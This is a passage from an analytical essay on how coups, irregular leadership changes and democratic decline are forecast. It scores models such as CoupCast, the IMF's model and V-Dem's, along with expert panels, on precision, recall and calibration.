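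Ulfelder's own claims were not much stronger than this. When a journalist coloured a world map by his 2013 estimates, he objected that the models "just aren't precise enough to sort countries that finely". Mic's *This Map Shows Where The Next Military Coup Will Likely Happen* reports that his 2014 map instead divided countries into fifths, using the plain average of two models. In tests on historical data, nearly 80% of the countries with coup attempts fell in the top fifth. In an example quoted in The Dish's *Calculating The Coup Odds* (2014), he said that if four countries had attempts in 2014, three would probably be in the top fifth and the other in the next. The top fifth of 160 countries is 32, so even if this example proved exactly right, there would be 29 false alarms, a precision of 9%.

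### A monthly model of leadership change

A yearly list doesn't show whether the danger is rising this month. Beger and colleagues tried to provide this information in work that the Task Force funded and received in May 2014. Their data cover up to 168 countries each month from March 2001 to March 2014, about 26,000 country-months in all, and include 45 irregular leadership changes, or one in every 580 country-months.

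Their models are split-population duration models. A duration model estimates how long something lasts, such as the time between irregular leadership changes. An ordinary one assumes that every country will eventually have such a change. A split-population model treats countries as a mixture of two groups, one that could have an irregular change and one that is effectively immune. Medical researchers use the same method to separate patients who may relapse from those who are cured. Without the split, decades of calm in Sweden would count as evidence about Mali, and the model would underestimate the risk in vulnerable countries and exaggerate how quickly it fades after a coup.

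Nobody can observe which group a quiet country belongs to, so the model estimates it. Let π be the probability that a country is immune, f(t) the probability that a vulnerable country has its next irregular change after t months, and S(t) the probability that it has had none by then. A period that ended in an irregular change contributes this to the fit:

(1 − π) × f(t)

A period that is still quiet contributes this:

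π + (1 − π) × S(t)

The second expression has two terms because a quiet country may be immune or may just have been lucky so far. Once fitted, the model gives each country a monthly risk, which is the risk it would face if it were vulnerable multiplied by the probability that it is. If a country like Mali would face a 2% risk in a given month, two years after its last coup, and is 90% likely to be vulnerable, its risk is 1.8%. (These numbers are invented.)

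Most of the data the researchers used to estimate the timing came from software that extracts from news reports who did what to whom, such as a protest against the government. Coverage is very uneven, with fewer than 300 recorded events per million people in Cameroon and Madagascar but more than 40,000 per million in Israel and Lebanon. Irregular changes are most common in the places that the news covers least. The researchers tried to correct for this using country totals, but it did not work.

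Because coups, rebellions and mass protests have different causes, the forecast combined seven models built on different themes. The models were fitted to data up to December 2009, then weighted by how well each one forecast the period from January 2010 to April 2012, with extra weight for forecasts that differed from the others. Data from May 2012 to March 2014 served as the test.

| Theme | Main predictors of vulnerability | Main predictors of timing | Weight | AUC-ROC in test |
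|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader characteristics | Time in power, how the leader took office | Dissidents' actions towards the government | 0.006 | 0.776 |
| Public discontent | Internet and phone use, excluded ethnic groups | Threats, demands, protests | 0.007 | 0.820 |
| Global instability (adapted from the Task Force) | Income, excluded ethnic groups | Factionalism, infant mortality, insurgency nearby | 0.006 | 0.726 |
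| Protest | Military spending, intense conflict | Protests, low-level conflict | 0.006 | 0.752 |
| Contagion | State terror, resistance, elections, population | Resistance and repression in neighbouring countries | 0.681 | 0.814 |
| Internal conflict | Income, elections, autocracy | Tension within government, protests, phone use | 0.290 | 0.743 |
| Financial | Income, state terror, elections | Inflation, currency reserves | 0.006 | 0.787 |
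| All seven combined | | | | 0.839 |

The combination of seven models beat each of them in the monthly test, but two models carried 97% of the weight. The contagion model probably got a large share partly because the weights were based on years when irregular changes in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen followed one another within 14 months. The public discontent model scored best of the seven in the test but had almost no influence on the combined forecasts.

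The test period contained only 8 country-months with an irregular change (11 according to an appendix). Each determines an eighth of the AUC-ROC, so the combined model's lead of 0.019 over its best component could disappear if that model ranked one event slightly lower. Beger and colleagues note that small changes in the number of events greatly affect the scores.

They also report a much higher AUC-ROC of 0.959 for whole years, which they calculated so that readers could compare their results with yearly models. To get a yearly probability, they combined the twelve monthly ones:

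p(year) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₂)

The forecast for each month uses data from the month before. A country's risk for 2013 therefore reflects protests in the summer and autumn of 2013, which nobody could have known about in January, and may even reflect turmoil that followed the event being forecast. It is harder to forecast the whole year's risk on 1 January, before any of this information exists.

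### Thailand in 2014 and Yemen in 2015

On 22 May 2014 the Thai army overthrew a caretaker government that had been in office for about two weeks. The same day, modellers announced on their blog, Predictive Heuristics, that they had predicted the coup. *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014) shows Thailand 4th of 168 countries in their forecast for April to September. That forecast used data only up to March, before a court removed the prime minister, Yingluck Shinawatra, on 7 May. Thailand was also 10th on Ulfelder's coup list for the year.

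Thailand's 4th place corresponded to a 9% probability of irregular leadership change within six months. A reader commented that this meant a 91% chance of no such change, and that anyone who read *The Economist* could list twenty shaky countries. Andreas Beger replied that 9% was 50 times the base rate and that the ranking mattered more than the probabilities. His comparison overstates Thailand's relative risk, because the base rate he used, 0.17%, covers only one month. Over six months the base rate is about 1%, so Thailand's risk was about nine times the average.

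That is still a useful warning, and probabilities this low are not necessarily a fault. A later version of the list, in Beger and colleagues' paper, ranks Ukraine first at 28%, Bosnia and Herzegovina second at 19%, Yemen third at 10% and Thailand fifth at 6%. No country from seventh place down exceeds 4%. The top twenty probabilities add up to about 1.2, so the model implied about one irregular change among those twenty countries, and Thailand had one.

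Ward and Beger (2017) report in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* that by 2015 the team was sending the Task Force a new six-month forecast every month, five days to two weeks after the start of the period it covered. The forecast for January to June 2015 came out later than planned and failed to predict the irregular leadership change in Yemen. President Abd-Rabbu Mansour Hadi resigned in January under pressure from the Houthi rebels who had taken the capital, withdrew his resignation in February, and fled to Saudi Arabia in March.

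Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* reviews the modellers' own forecasts. They had expected a short list of seven countries, led by Burkina Faso at 5.8%, to include half of all irregular changes. Adding the next 25 countries was expected to raise that share to 75%. Yemen ranked 33rd, just outside the longer list. The model's probabilities implied a 74% chance that none of the seven countries on the short list would have an irregular change.

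A year earlier, the model had ranked Yemen 3rd. The team found that Yemen ranked that high only if they used the previous year's models, left out data from the 1990s, and kept some suspicious figures for the share of Yemenis excluded from power because of their ethnicity. The source for those figures ended in 2010 with a value of zero, and a routine for filling gaps then raised it to about 20%. The impressive 2014 forecast therefore depended partly on a data error, and correcting the error made the next forecast worse.

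The news data captured part of the crisis. After mass protests in August 2014, Yemen rose to 9th in the September forecast. The Houthis took the capital that month, but Yemen then fell in the rankings as the situation got worse. The team concluded that the case gave them no reason to change their methods. This seems right, since redesigning a model around one miss can easily overfit it. They said their AUC-ROC was consistently in the high 0.8s, but that they were "just starting to scratch the surface" on precision.

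### The 2017 coup forecasts

Ulfelder stopped making his yearly coup lists after 2015, and Beger and Michael Ward revived the idea for 2017. They used Powell and Thyne's data and about as many kinds of predictor as they could collect, including regime type, income, infant mortality, food and oil prices, phone ownership, a leader's years in office and past coups. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* explains the method. They fitted a lasso regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random samples of the data. They did this separately for successful and failed coups, and averaged the two models' results for each. The risk of any attempt is the chance of at least one coup, successful or failed. Turkey's risks of 4% for a successful coup and 6% for a failed one give 1 − 0.96 × 0.94, or about 10%.

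Models fitted to data from 1960–2006 scored 0.806 on AUC-ROC and 0.052 on AUC-PR when predicting coup attempts in 2007–2016. With two to four attempts a year in 161 countries, guessing would score between 0.012 and 0.025 on AUC-PR, so the models did two to four times better than guessing on that measure. The researchers say that most of the positive predictions were wrong. They left out measures of the armed forces, such as budgets and rival security services, because too many values were missing, and they note that the factors of most interest, such as infighting among officers, are hard to measure at all. Gaps in other variables also excluded about 30% of coup attempts since 1960, many of them in newly independent states, where coups were especially likely.

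In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) reported that Burundi had the highest coup risk for 2017, at 12%. According to a headline, Thailand's defence ministry responded to an estimate of 11% by calling a coup unlikely, which is consistent with that estimate.

Ward and Beger tested whether their method would have foreseen the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, and concluded that it worked. Fitted only to earlier data, the model ranked Turkey 26th of 161 countries for a coup attempt in 2016 and 11th for a failed one. Its 2015 forecast had not rated Turkey as high risk, so the model did detect a change. Turkey would have been on a watch list of the top thirty countries, but not the top ten. Ward and Beger produced the 2016 forecast after the coup attempt, when they already knew the outcome.

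Ward and Beger's probabilities for 2017 added up to about five coup attempts worldwide, three successful and two failed. The clearest case that year was Zimbabwe, where the army forced out Robert Mugabe in November, and it may be the only one that meets Powell and Thyne's definition. If the expected number were truly five, a year with one attempt or none would occur about one time in 25, compared with one time in five if it were three. Ward and Beger had warned that their total was probably too high, because the models were trained on decades with five to ten attempts a year, while there had been two to four a year since 2001.

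Their estimate for the United States suggests where some of the excess came from. They put the US risk at 2%, which ranked it 103rd, mainly because American infant mortality is high for a rich democracy. Three years earlier, Ulfelder's model had put the US risk at 0.15%, according to The Dish. If the country ranked 103rd has a 2% risk, the 73 countries ranked 31st to 103rd together account for at least about 1.5 expected attempts a year, roughly half the number that actually occurred. Such overestimates would hardly matter to a user comparing Burundi with Canada, but they would mislead one who wanted to know whether a stable country had become slightly less stable, since two reasonable models differed by a factor of thirteen for the United States.

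### CoupCast

CoupCast was for some years the best-known public coup forecast. Curtis Bell developed it at One Earth Future, an American non-profit, and Clayton Besaw and Matthew Frank later ran it. In 2019 The Economist's *How to predict a coup* called it perhaps the most rigorous quantitative forecast of sudden regime change.

The forecasting system combined two models and estimated each national leader's probability of being overthrown by a coup in a given month (*Predicting Regime Change*). The team chose its inputs from academic research on what makes coups likely. These included past coup attempts, economic downturns, food shortages, and whether the country had a military government or a young democracy (Reyna and Ben Hammou, 2022, *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali*).

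Such forecasts can be difficult to score. On 17 May 2022 Mali's ruling junta announced that soldiers backed by a Western state had tried to overthrow its leader, Assimi Goïta, five days earlier, and that it had arrested ten people. CoupCast's estimate for Mali that month was high. But observers had seen no troop movements, and some suspected that the junta had invented the plot to discredit France or to tighten its hold on a restless army. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup requires an overt attempt, so May 2022 cannot count as a success for the forecast even if the plot was real. A high estimate can also make a false accusation of a coup plot more believable.

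Whether Chad had a coup in April 2021 depends on how the event is defined. President Idriss Déby died that month after fighting with rebels, and the army installed his son. The RAND Forecasting Initiative counts the installation as a coup, but a forecast of whether a coup would overthrow Déby should be scored as no coup, because none overthrew him.

One Earth Future transferred CoupCast to the University of Central Florida in December 2021, and Jonathan Powell, who co-authored the coup dataset, now directs it at the University of Kentucky. In January 2026 the project's page still listed a relaunch for spring 2025. The public archive of estimates ends in August 2021. The archive is part of REIGN, a One Earth Future dataset on the world's leaders and elections that other forecasters also used, including Predictive Heuristics for its 2020 coup forecasts. The regular public record of the best-known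 forecast therefore ended just as coups were becoming more frequent, and nobody has a continuous series of its monthly estimates to score against the coups of 2022 and 2023.

### The IMF's model and more recent ones

After the coups in the Sahel, the belt of countries along the southern edge of the Sahara, seven researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) worked on forecasting coups. *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024) used 55 predictors for 192 countries, with a larger share of economic data than earlier models. CoupCast and the 2017 forecasts had already applied machine learning to coups, though the IMF researchers believed they were the first to do so.

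The researchers compared a random forest with XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Five times, they fitted both models to all years up to a cutoff and tested them on the next two years, which is closer to real forecasting than testing on randomly chosen years. They then applied the better model to 2020–2022, which they had held out, and it achieved an AUC-ROC of 0.878. Nine of the ten countries with recent coups or coup attempts were among the 25 with the highest average predicted risk, with Myanmar the exception.

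The model's recall was 90% (nine of ten) and its precision was 36% (nine of 25), far better than any earlier coup model achieved. Much of the difference arises because the coups were counted over nearly four years, from January 2020 to September 2023. A country with an 11% risk each year has about a 36% chance of at least one coup in that time, so the model's precision over a single year was probably close to that of Ulfelder's top fifth.

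The ranking also benefited from hindsight. Cebotari and colleagues averaged each country's risk over 2020, 2021 and 2022, and a recent coup is one of the model's strongest predictors. Mali's coup in August 2020 therefore raised its estimated risk for 2021, which raised the average that placed it among the top 25. A stricter test would rank countries only once, using data from 2019.

The other 16 countries in the top 25 had no coup. The IMF did not name them, because of what the paper calls "understandable sensitivities". The Fund lends to some of these governments, so its reluctance is understandable, but without the names outsiders cannot check whether the same countries are false alarms every year.

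Cebotari and colleagues found that weak growth, high inflation and conflict raise the estimated risk most in countries that are already poor, unequal and badly governed. They warn that neither of their methods identifies causes, but still conclude that donors and lenders should stay engaged in fragile countries because support is likely to be especially beneficial there. That conclusion requires a forecast of what would happen if support were given, which the model cannot provide. A loan could also help a government stay in power unlawfully.

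More recent models come from four master's students at the London School of Economics, who studied 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. In *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, the military's influence in government is more than six times as important as the next predictor. A coup in the past five years is associated with a risk about 10 percentage points higher. One of the models identifies the past cases that most resemble a given country. For Burkina Faso in 2022, nine of the ten closest matches had gone on to have coups, and Burkina Faso then had two that year.

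The students report neither precision nor recall, and their account of Haiti raises doubts about calibration. They call its estimated risk of about 0.3 in 2024 relatively low, but any of the earlier models would have put a country with a 30% risk at the top of the world ranking. Probabilities on that scale can still rank countries, but they can't be yearly frequencies of coups. As evidence that Haiti was in danger, the students note that its risk was 1.57 standard deviations above its own historical average a few weeks before what they count as a coup. If risks were normally distributed, about 9 of 150 countries would be that far above their own average at any time. The measure could help analysts notice change, but one success doesn't show how many false alarms it raises.

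| Forecast | Event and test period | AUC-ROC | Recall and precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulfelder, 2014 list | Coup attempts, historical data | – | Nearly 80% in the top fifth; precision about 9% if four countries have attempts |
| Beger and colleagues | Irregular leadership changes by month, 2012–14 | 0.839 | 27% and 7% at a threshold of 1% |
| Predictive Heuristics, 2017 list | Coup attempts by year, 2007–16 | 0.806 | AUC-PR 0.052 |
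| Cebotari and colleagues | Coup attempts, 2020–23 | 0.878 | 90% and 36% for the top 25 countries over nearly four years |
| LSE | Coup events, 1980–2024 | – | Not given |

The AUC-ROC scores in the table are too similar, and come from too few events, to show that any method is better than the others. They also give no evidence that forecasting improved much between 2014 and 2024, even though the later models had more data and more flexible algorithms. Cebotari and colleagues say that their model mainly picks up lasting differences between countries rather than passing shocks. It deliberately leaves out immediate triggers, such as the dismissal of the head of Niger's presidential guard, which reportedly set off the July 2023 coup.

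### How the fall and return of coups affect calibration

Powell and Thyne's list contained 491 coup attempts in 97 countries between 1950 and early September 2023, and almost exactly half succeeded, according to Cebotari and colleagues. Attempts peaked at 18 in 1966. They averaged 12 a year in the 1960s and 3 a year from 2010 to 2019, the lowest of any decade. There were 15 attempts between January 2020 and September 2023, about 4 a year, and all but one were in sub-Saharan Africa.

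Counts after that are less settled. A successful coup followed in Madagascar in October 2025. According to AllMind AI's *Coups in Africa 2025*, security forces moved against Guinea-Bissau's president that November, and soldiers in Benin briefly announced in December that they had deposed theirs. The attempt in Niger in August 2026 brings the total since 2020 to at least 19, not counting any events from late 2023 or 2024. South Korea's 2024 martial law decree would be excluded anyway because it was a self-coup. Powell and Thyne have announced "substantial revisions" to their data, so the earlier totals may also change.

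The base rate depends on how a coup is defined. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. Successful and failed coups alone average nearly 11 a year, compared with fewer than 7 on Powell and Thyne's list. A well-calibrated model built on the Cline Center's data should therefore produce higher probabilities than one built on Powell and Thyne's.

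The long decline in coup attempts made models like the one for 2017 overestimate the risk, and the usual remedy is to scale the odds to the current base rate. If the forecast total for 2017 should have been three attempts rather than five, Burundi's probability falls from 12% to about 8%. A forecaster who made this correction in 2019, using the base rate of the 2010s, would have expected about 11 attempts between January 2020 and September 2023, but there were 15.

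That gap is smaller than talk of a surge suggests. If attempts were independent, a period with an expected 11 would produce 15 or more about one time in seven by chance. The change in where they happened is much harder to explain by chance. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 48 countries and had 14 attempts in under four years, a risk of nearly 8% per country per year. Elsewhere the rate was about one attempt per 500 country-years. Raising every country's probability by a third to match the new total would have left the estimates for the Sahel far too low and made those for Latin America worse. EIFO, Denmark's export and investment fund, also notes the concentration in the Sahel and has built a model of regime risk meant to detect early signs of such changes.

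Some predictors can make forecasts worse when the frequency of coups changes. Ward and Beger suggested that the internet and mobile phones had made coups rarer, because seizing the radio station was no longer enough to convince a country that the plotters had won. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan rallied his supporters by video call. Ward and Beger's models included phone and internet use, but both had spread while coups declined, so a model may just associate later years with lower risk. Phones kept spreading after 2020, and such a model would have lowered its estimates while coups increased.

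A history of recent coups is a more dependable predictor, and Niger's experience suggests why. General Abdourahamane Tchiani seized power there in 2023, saying that the elected government had failed to contain jihadist insurgents. Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, argues in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that juntas which take power promising better security and fail to provide it turn their own soldiers against them. Violence in Niger worsened under Tchiani. In 2025 soldiers at a desert garrison mutinied over their living conditions and detained the senior officers who came to negotiate. Soldiers fought in the capital in August 2026, and some of them were from the south-west, where the army has suffered some of its heaviest losses.

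Over the same period, Tchiani made himself transitional president until at least 2030, dissolved the political parties and promoted officers with personal ties to him. A model that rated Niger as a high coup risk in 2026 would have been right, but its users could easily have misread the rating as a sign that Tchiani's hold on power was weak. Voters and parties had already lost any lawful way to remove him, and the risk of a coup came from the army that kept him in office.

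## V-Dem's forecasts of democratic decline

A coup usually succeeds or fails within a week, but most recent democratic breakdowns cannot be dated so precisely. In *Democracy Facing Global Challenges*, Lührmann, Gastaldi and colleagues (2019) counted nine democracies that broke down in the ten years to 2018. Only Mali's ended suddenly, in a military coup. The other eight, including Turkey, Venezuela, Serbia and Zambia, eroded gradually, which coup models are not designed to detect.

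Hungary's democracy eroded in steps. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party changed the media rules before the 2014 election, brought the independent election commission under government control, and later restricted the courts, universities and associations. On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, the country fell from 0.74 in 2008 to 0.44 in 2018. Lührmann, Maerz and colleagues (2020), in *Autocratization Surges*, then classed it as an electoral autocracy, the first in the European Union. Reasonable observers could disagree about when Hungarian democracy ended, or whether it did, so a forecaster needs a rule for when a decline counts as an event. V-Dem's rule depends on experts, who rate each year after it ends.

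### How ratings become events

V-Dem typically asks five experts on each country a long list of narrow questions. In one, experts rate how far the authorities respect academic and cultural freedom on political issues, from 0 (frequent censorship and intimidation) to 4 (no restrictions). Because one expert may answer "somewhat respected" where another would answer "weakly respected", a statistical model estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is. The estimates are based partly on the answers of experts who rate several countries and partly on ratings that many experts give to descriptions of invented countries. The adjusted answers feed into indices, and cut-offs on those indices help sort countries into four categories, from liberal democracy to closed autocracy.

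The cut-offs can turn a tiny change into an adverse regime transition. V-Dem recorded one for Albania in 2017, when its score on an index of liberal institutions fell from 0.80 to 0.79, just below the cut-off of 0.8. That transition counts the same as Togo's, which came after the government had banned all protest and imprisoned opposition leaders, and Amnesty International had reported torture.

A large decline can also go unrecorded. Poland dropped to electoral democracy in 2015, and its government then gave politicians more control over the courts and election bodies. But it stayed an electoral democracy, so there was no further event for a model to predict.

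### The model and its test scores

Richard Morgan, Andreas Beger and Adam Glynn built the forecasting model and described it in *Varieties of Forecasts* (2019). Beger had also worked on the forecasts of coups and irregular leadership changes. The model estimates the probability that a country will drop at least one step within two years. It uses more than 400 variables, most of them V-Dem's own, along with data on population, income, ethnic groups' access to power, coups and armed conflict.

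The forecast is the unweighted average of probabilities from three machine-learning methods. One is a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks the weights of unhelpful predictors. The other two are a random forest and a gradient-boosted forest, the same kinds of method that the IMF researchers compared. Averaging reduces the effect of each method's peculiarities, and the forecasters found that it also improved accuracy.

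V-Dem tested the model by repeating the steps of a real forecast. It first trained the model on data from 1970 to 2009 and used the 2010 data to forecast 2011–12. It then added a year of data and repeated the process. For test forecasts from 2010 to 2019, V-Dem reports an AUC-ROC of 0.85 and an AUC-PR of 0.45.

The model ranked a country that had a transition above one that did not 85% of the time. If a user read down the ranking and stopped at each country that had a transition, on average roughly 45% of the countries read by then would have had one. That is eleven times the level expected from guessing, about 4%, compared with two to four times for the 2017 coup model.

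This comparison is probably too generous. The share of positive cases ranged from 1.4% to 10% across years, and in 2017–18 it was 8.3%, or 14 of 169 countries. The model's AUC-PR for that period was 0.37, between four and five times what random guessing would score. Its AUC-ROC was 0.81, about the same as the coup model's.

The target is also easier to predict than a coup in one respect. The model's inputs include each country's current ratings, which show which countries are just above a cut-off. This makes some transitions easy to anticipate, including ones as slight as Albania's. Coup forecasters have no comparable measure of how close a country is to a coup.

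Hindsight may also have helped the model, as it may have with the Task Force's factionalism scores. Because V-Dem revises past scores in every edition, the 2016 ratings that the model used to "forecast" 2017–18 were not the ones available at the start of 2017.

### The high-risk lists and what happened

Lührmann and colleagues listed the ten countries that the model would have ranked highest for 2017–18: Kenya, Guinea-Bissau, Moldova, Albania, the Philippines, Togo, Mali, Lesotho, Ivory Coast and Kosovo. Five of the ten, including Albania and Togo, had a transition.

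| | Transition in 2017–18 | No transition |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 5 | 5 |
| Other 159 countries | 9 | 150 |

At this threshold, precision was 50%, recall was 36% and the false-alarm rate was 3%. Countries in the top ten had a 50% risk, compared with 8% for all countries. Absence from the list was much less informative, because the remaining countries still had a risk of nearly 6% and accounted for most of the transitions. Catching most declines would have required a far longer list, with many more false alarms.

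Under the model's probabilities, the most likely number of transitions among the ten was three, and the chance of five or more was 14%. The actual count of five is not unlikely enough to show that the probabilities were too low, particularly in a period with about twice the usual number of transitions.

The first real forecast appeared in May 2019 and covered 2019 and 2020, so four months of the period had already passed. The ten countries ranked most at risk were the Philippines, Fiji, Mali, Hungary, Guatemala, Kosovo, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Tanzania. The researchers put the chance of at least two transitions among them at 75%.

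Hungary, ranked fourth, became an autocracy, as the model had forecast. It was already close to being one in 2018, but no liberal democracy had become an autocracy in recent times, so a forecaster relying on precedent might have expected Hungary to remain a democracy. The forecast for Mali, ranked third, also appears to have been correct. The army overthrew Mali's president in August 2020, and V-Dem's lowest category is for countries that do not hold multiparty elections for their chief executive. The model did not forecast that Hungary would decline through legislation and Mali through a coup.

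Moldova looks like a false alarm, since its sitting president lost the November 2020 election and left office. India looks like a miss. It was not in the top ten, but V-Dem described it in early 2020 as close to losing its status as a democracy and a year later classed it as an electoral autocracy. Under the usual scores, a miss on India, with 1.3 billion people, counts the same as a miss on the Seychelles, with about 95,000.

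These verdicts may change, because later editions of V-Dem's data revise earlier years. The 2019 edition counted 99 democracies in 2018, but the 2020 edition put the all-time peak at 98, in 2010, so it had reclassified at least one of those 99 countries. If a later edition moved Hungary's fall from 2019 back to 2018, the model's best-known success would no longer count as one. A fair test would score each forecast against the first edition that covers the whole forecast period, and then against a later edition to see how much the result depends on revisions.

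The public forecasts end with 2022–23. V-Dem Institute's *Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)*, the project's code page, says the team lacks the resources to develop the model further but might still update the forecasts. The model therefore had no current public forecast when the United States fell from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, called this the first such loss of status in over 50 years, according to IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates*.

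V-Dem did give warnings in words. In 2019, Lührmann and colleagues judged that American institutions were largely withstanding President Trump's attacks on them. In March 2025, Nord, Altman and colleagues wrote in *Democracy Report 2025* that the new Trump administration's actions amounted to an attempt to steer the country towards democratic breakdown. The country's one-step fall that year stopped short of breakdown. The report also has a watchlist of seven countries close to qualifying as autocratizing, including Cyprus, Slovakia and Slovenia. Because neither warning came with a probability, neither can be checked for calibration.

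Of the 45 countries that the 2025 report classed as autocratizing, 27 had been democracies when their decline began, and only 9 still were. Nord and colleagues call this a fatality rate of 67%. The rate covers only declines still under way, so it isn't the chance that a democracy entering decline today will break down. It excludes Poland and Brazil, which declined but remained democracies, because by 2024 they counted as democratizing. Leaving out such recoveries probably makes the rate overstate how often decline ends in breakdown.

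### The Democratic Space Barometer

A companion forecast, the Democratic Space Barometer, uses separate V-Dem indices instead of the four-step scale. Beger, Maxwell and Morgan, in *2022-2023 Forecasts*, cover six areas: civil society, public corruption, elections, checks on the government, individual freedoms and the media. A large enough fall in an area's index from one year to the next counts as a closing event, and a large enough rise counts as an opening event. Twelve random forests, one for each type of event in each area, estimate the risk over two years for 169 countries.

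This is more useful to someone planning an aid programme, who needs to know whether the press or the courts are at risk. The six areas come from workshops with donors and aid organisations in 2016. CEPPS, a consortium of American democracy-aid groups, offers exercises for using the forecasts in planning. The Barometer can also register a crackdown in a country that stays on the same step. But a closing event is a large change within a single year, so a country that declines a little every year could decline a long way without one.

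Some countries have a high probability of both opening and closing. Beger and colleagues suggest that such a country may be at a crossroads and "prime for intervention", though they add that this would take more specific evidence than their models provide. Their caution is important because outside help could do harm as easily as good in a volatile situation. The forecasts don't estimate the effects of any intervention.

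### Are the experts too gloomy?

The Barometer and the transition forecasts both depend on the ratings being right, but *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) questions the trend in those ratings. Expert ratings show a global decline in democracy over the decade before the paper, yet it found little sign of one in indicators that need little judgment, such as how well incumbents do in elections and how many journalists are killed.

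Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between expert ratings and objective indicators. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that objective indicators do not capture, or experts may have become harsher, perhaps because the news is full of stories about democracy in danger. Little and Meng think coder bias probably accounts for at least some of the gap. They accept that a major decline could be taking place in ways only expert judgment can detect, but argue that the existing evidence does not establish it.

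In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Carl Henrik Knutsen, Edgell, Medzihorsky, Lindberg and colleagues reply that several measures of democracy show the decline even though they use radically different methods. They describe the choice of measure as a trade-off between covering the whole concept of democracy and limiting bias. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Freedom House, whose ratings had fallen for 17 years in a row, attributes the disagreement to the narrower range of indicators that Little and Meng use.

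The replies' criticism about coverage has merit, because election results are a poor guide to whether an election was fair. In Malaysia in 2018, an incumbent lost despite having manipulated the vote, and that loss would count as a sign of healthy democracy in a tally of defeated incumbents. A narrow win by an incumbent who has taken over the television stations looks the same in the results as a narrow win in a fair contest.

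However, agreement between several expert-based measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because experts who all read the same alarming news could lower their ratings together, whatever method combines them. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for stricter experts by comparing experts with one another, so it would not correct for a shift that all of them share.

The pattern of decline does not show whether democracy is really eroding or the experts are biased. In 2024, freedom of expression was worsening in 44 countries, the quality of elections in 25 and the rule of law in 18. General pessimism among the experts might be expected to lower all three about equally. But media self-censorship is much harder to observe than a stolen election. Larger declines in freedom of expression would therefore be expected if experts were biased, and also if autocrats were choosing methods that are hard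 to detect.

A better test would be to have experts rate the same descriptions of invented countries again several years later. Lower ratings would mean that the experts had become harsher. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, instead map observable facts onto the experts' scores, which links the two kinds of evidence at issue in the dispute. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their response to the commentaries, Little and Meng write that they had not meant to give a definitive answer about the global trend.

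Democratic Erosion (2025), a research and teaching consortium, recommends choosing a measure to suit the question, because subjective measures are more open to bias and objective ones can miss what is hard to count. Forecasters have less freedom to choose because a model needs one definition of the event for every country and year, and it will learn any errors in that definition.

If experts have become more pessimistic, V-Dem's model is partly forecasting their pessimism. This would distort the forecasts most for countries near the cut-offs. At a rate of 4%, about seven of 169 countries have a transition in a two-year period, so a small shared drop in ratings that pushed three borderline countries over a cut-off would raise the total by nearly half. The published test scores would not reveal the problem, because the same ratings are used to decide what counts as a hit. Removing Albania alone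 from the 2017–18 results lowers precision from 50% to 40% and recall from 36% to 31%. The ranking of countries might hold up fairly well, since a general shift affects all of them, but the probabilities would be too high as forecasts of real decline.

If leaders have become subtler instead, the ratings are right and a model trained only on objective indicators would miss the main danger. The older training data would then be a problem, because many of the declines since 1970 came through coups and open repression, and their warning signs may not help predict declines under leaders who work through legislation and media ownership. The model's results for 2010–2019 suggest that this did not seriously weaken its forecasts in that decade, but leaders could change tactics again.

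Both explanations could be partly true, and their balance may differ between countries. Some evidence suggests that experts on the United States have been too pessimistic, but that is little reason to doubt the ratings of Nicaragua. A global bias would not mean that every national decline was illusory, since Little and Meng's argument concerns the worldwide trend. Replacing the experts with language models that reproduce V-Dem's ratings would preserve any bias in those ratings.

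### Forecasting different kinds of breakdown

A newer project forecasts events that are easier to date. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, presented in 2025, describes monthly forecasts for four types of breakdown: coups, self-coups, popular uprisings and liberalization guided by the incumbent. In the last type, a regime ends because its leaders open it up, so "breakdown" here does not always mean a loss of democracy. The forecasts extend three years ahead and draw on a record of more than 2,000 regime changes over more than 230 years, including how each regime ended.

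Djuve and co-authors start with a baseline model that uses a small set of predictors chosen from research on regime change, compare it with models built around particular themes, and combine models for the final forecasts. They call the models "high-performing" in the abstract but give no scores there, so the models' performance cannot yet be compared with V-Dem's results.

The V-Dem and Task Force models' warnings do not distinguish threats to the government from threats by the government, a weakness that separating the types would address. But none of the four types covers a slow decline like Hungary's. Self-coups are also very rare. Goldsmith's count of 147 between 1950 and 2022 is about one per 900 country-months, assuming an average of 150 countries. A monthly model with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would raise more than 50 false alarms for each self-coup it caught.

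## Expert panels and forecasting crowds

Statistical models learn from past cases, but some events that worry observers of a democracy have never happened. No US president has ever pardoned himself, for example. People can still put a probability on such an event, and researchers can score it later. Two public records show how well this works: surveys of US political scientists about threats to American democracy, and a crowd's forecasts of coups in Africa.

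### Sixty-nine threats to American democracy

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, has surveyed academics at US universities since 2017. Respondents rate American democracy and estimate the chance of specific events, such as election disputes that lead to more than ten deaths. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compared forecasts from four surveys with the outcomes of 69 clearly negative events. Each event had 254 forecasts on average.

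The experts greatly overestimated the risks. They gave the events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% happened. In the October 2024 survey, the average was 44%, and only 11% happened.

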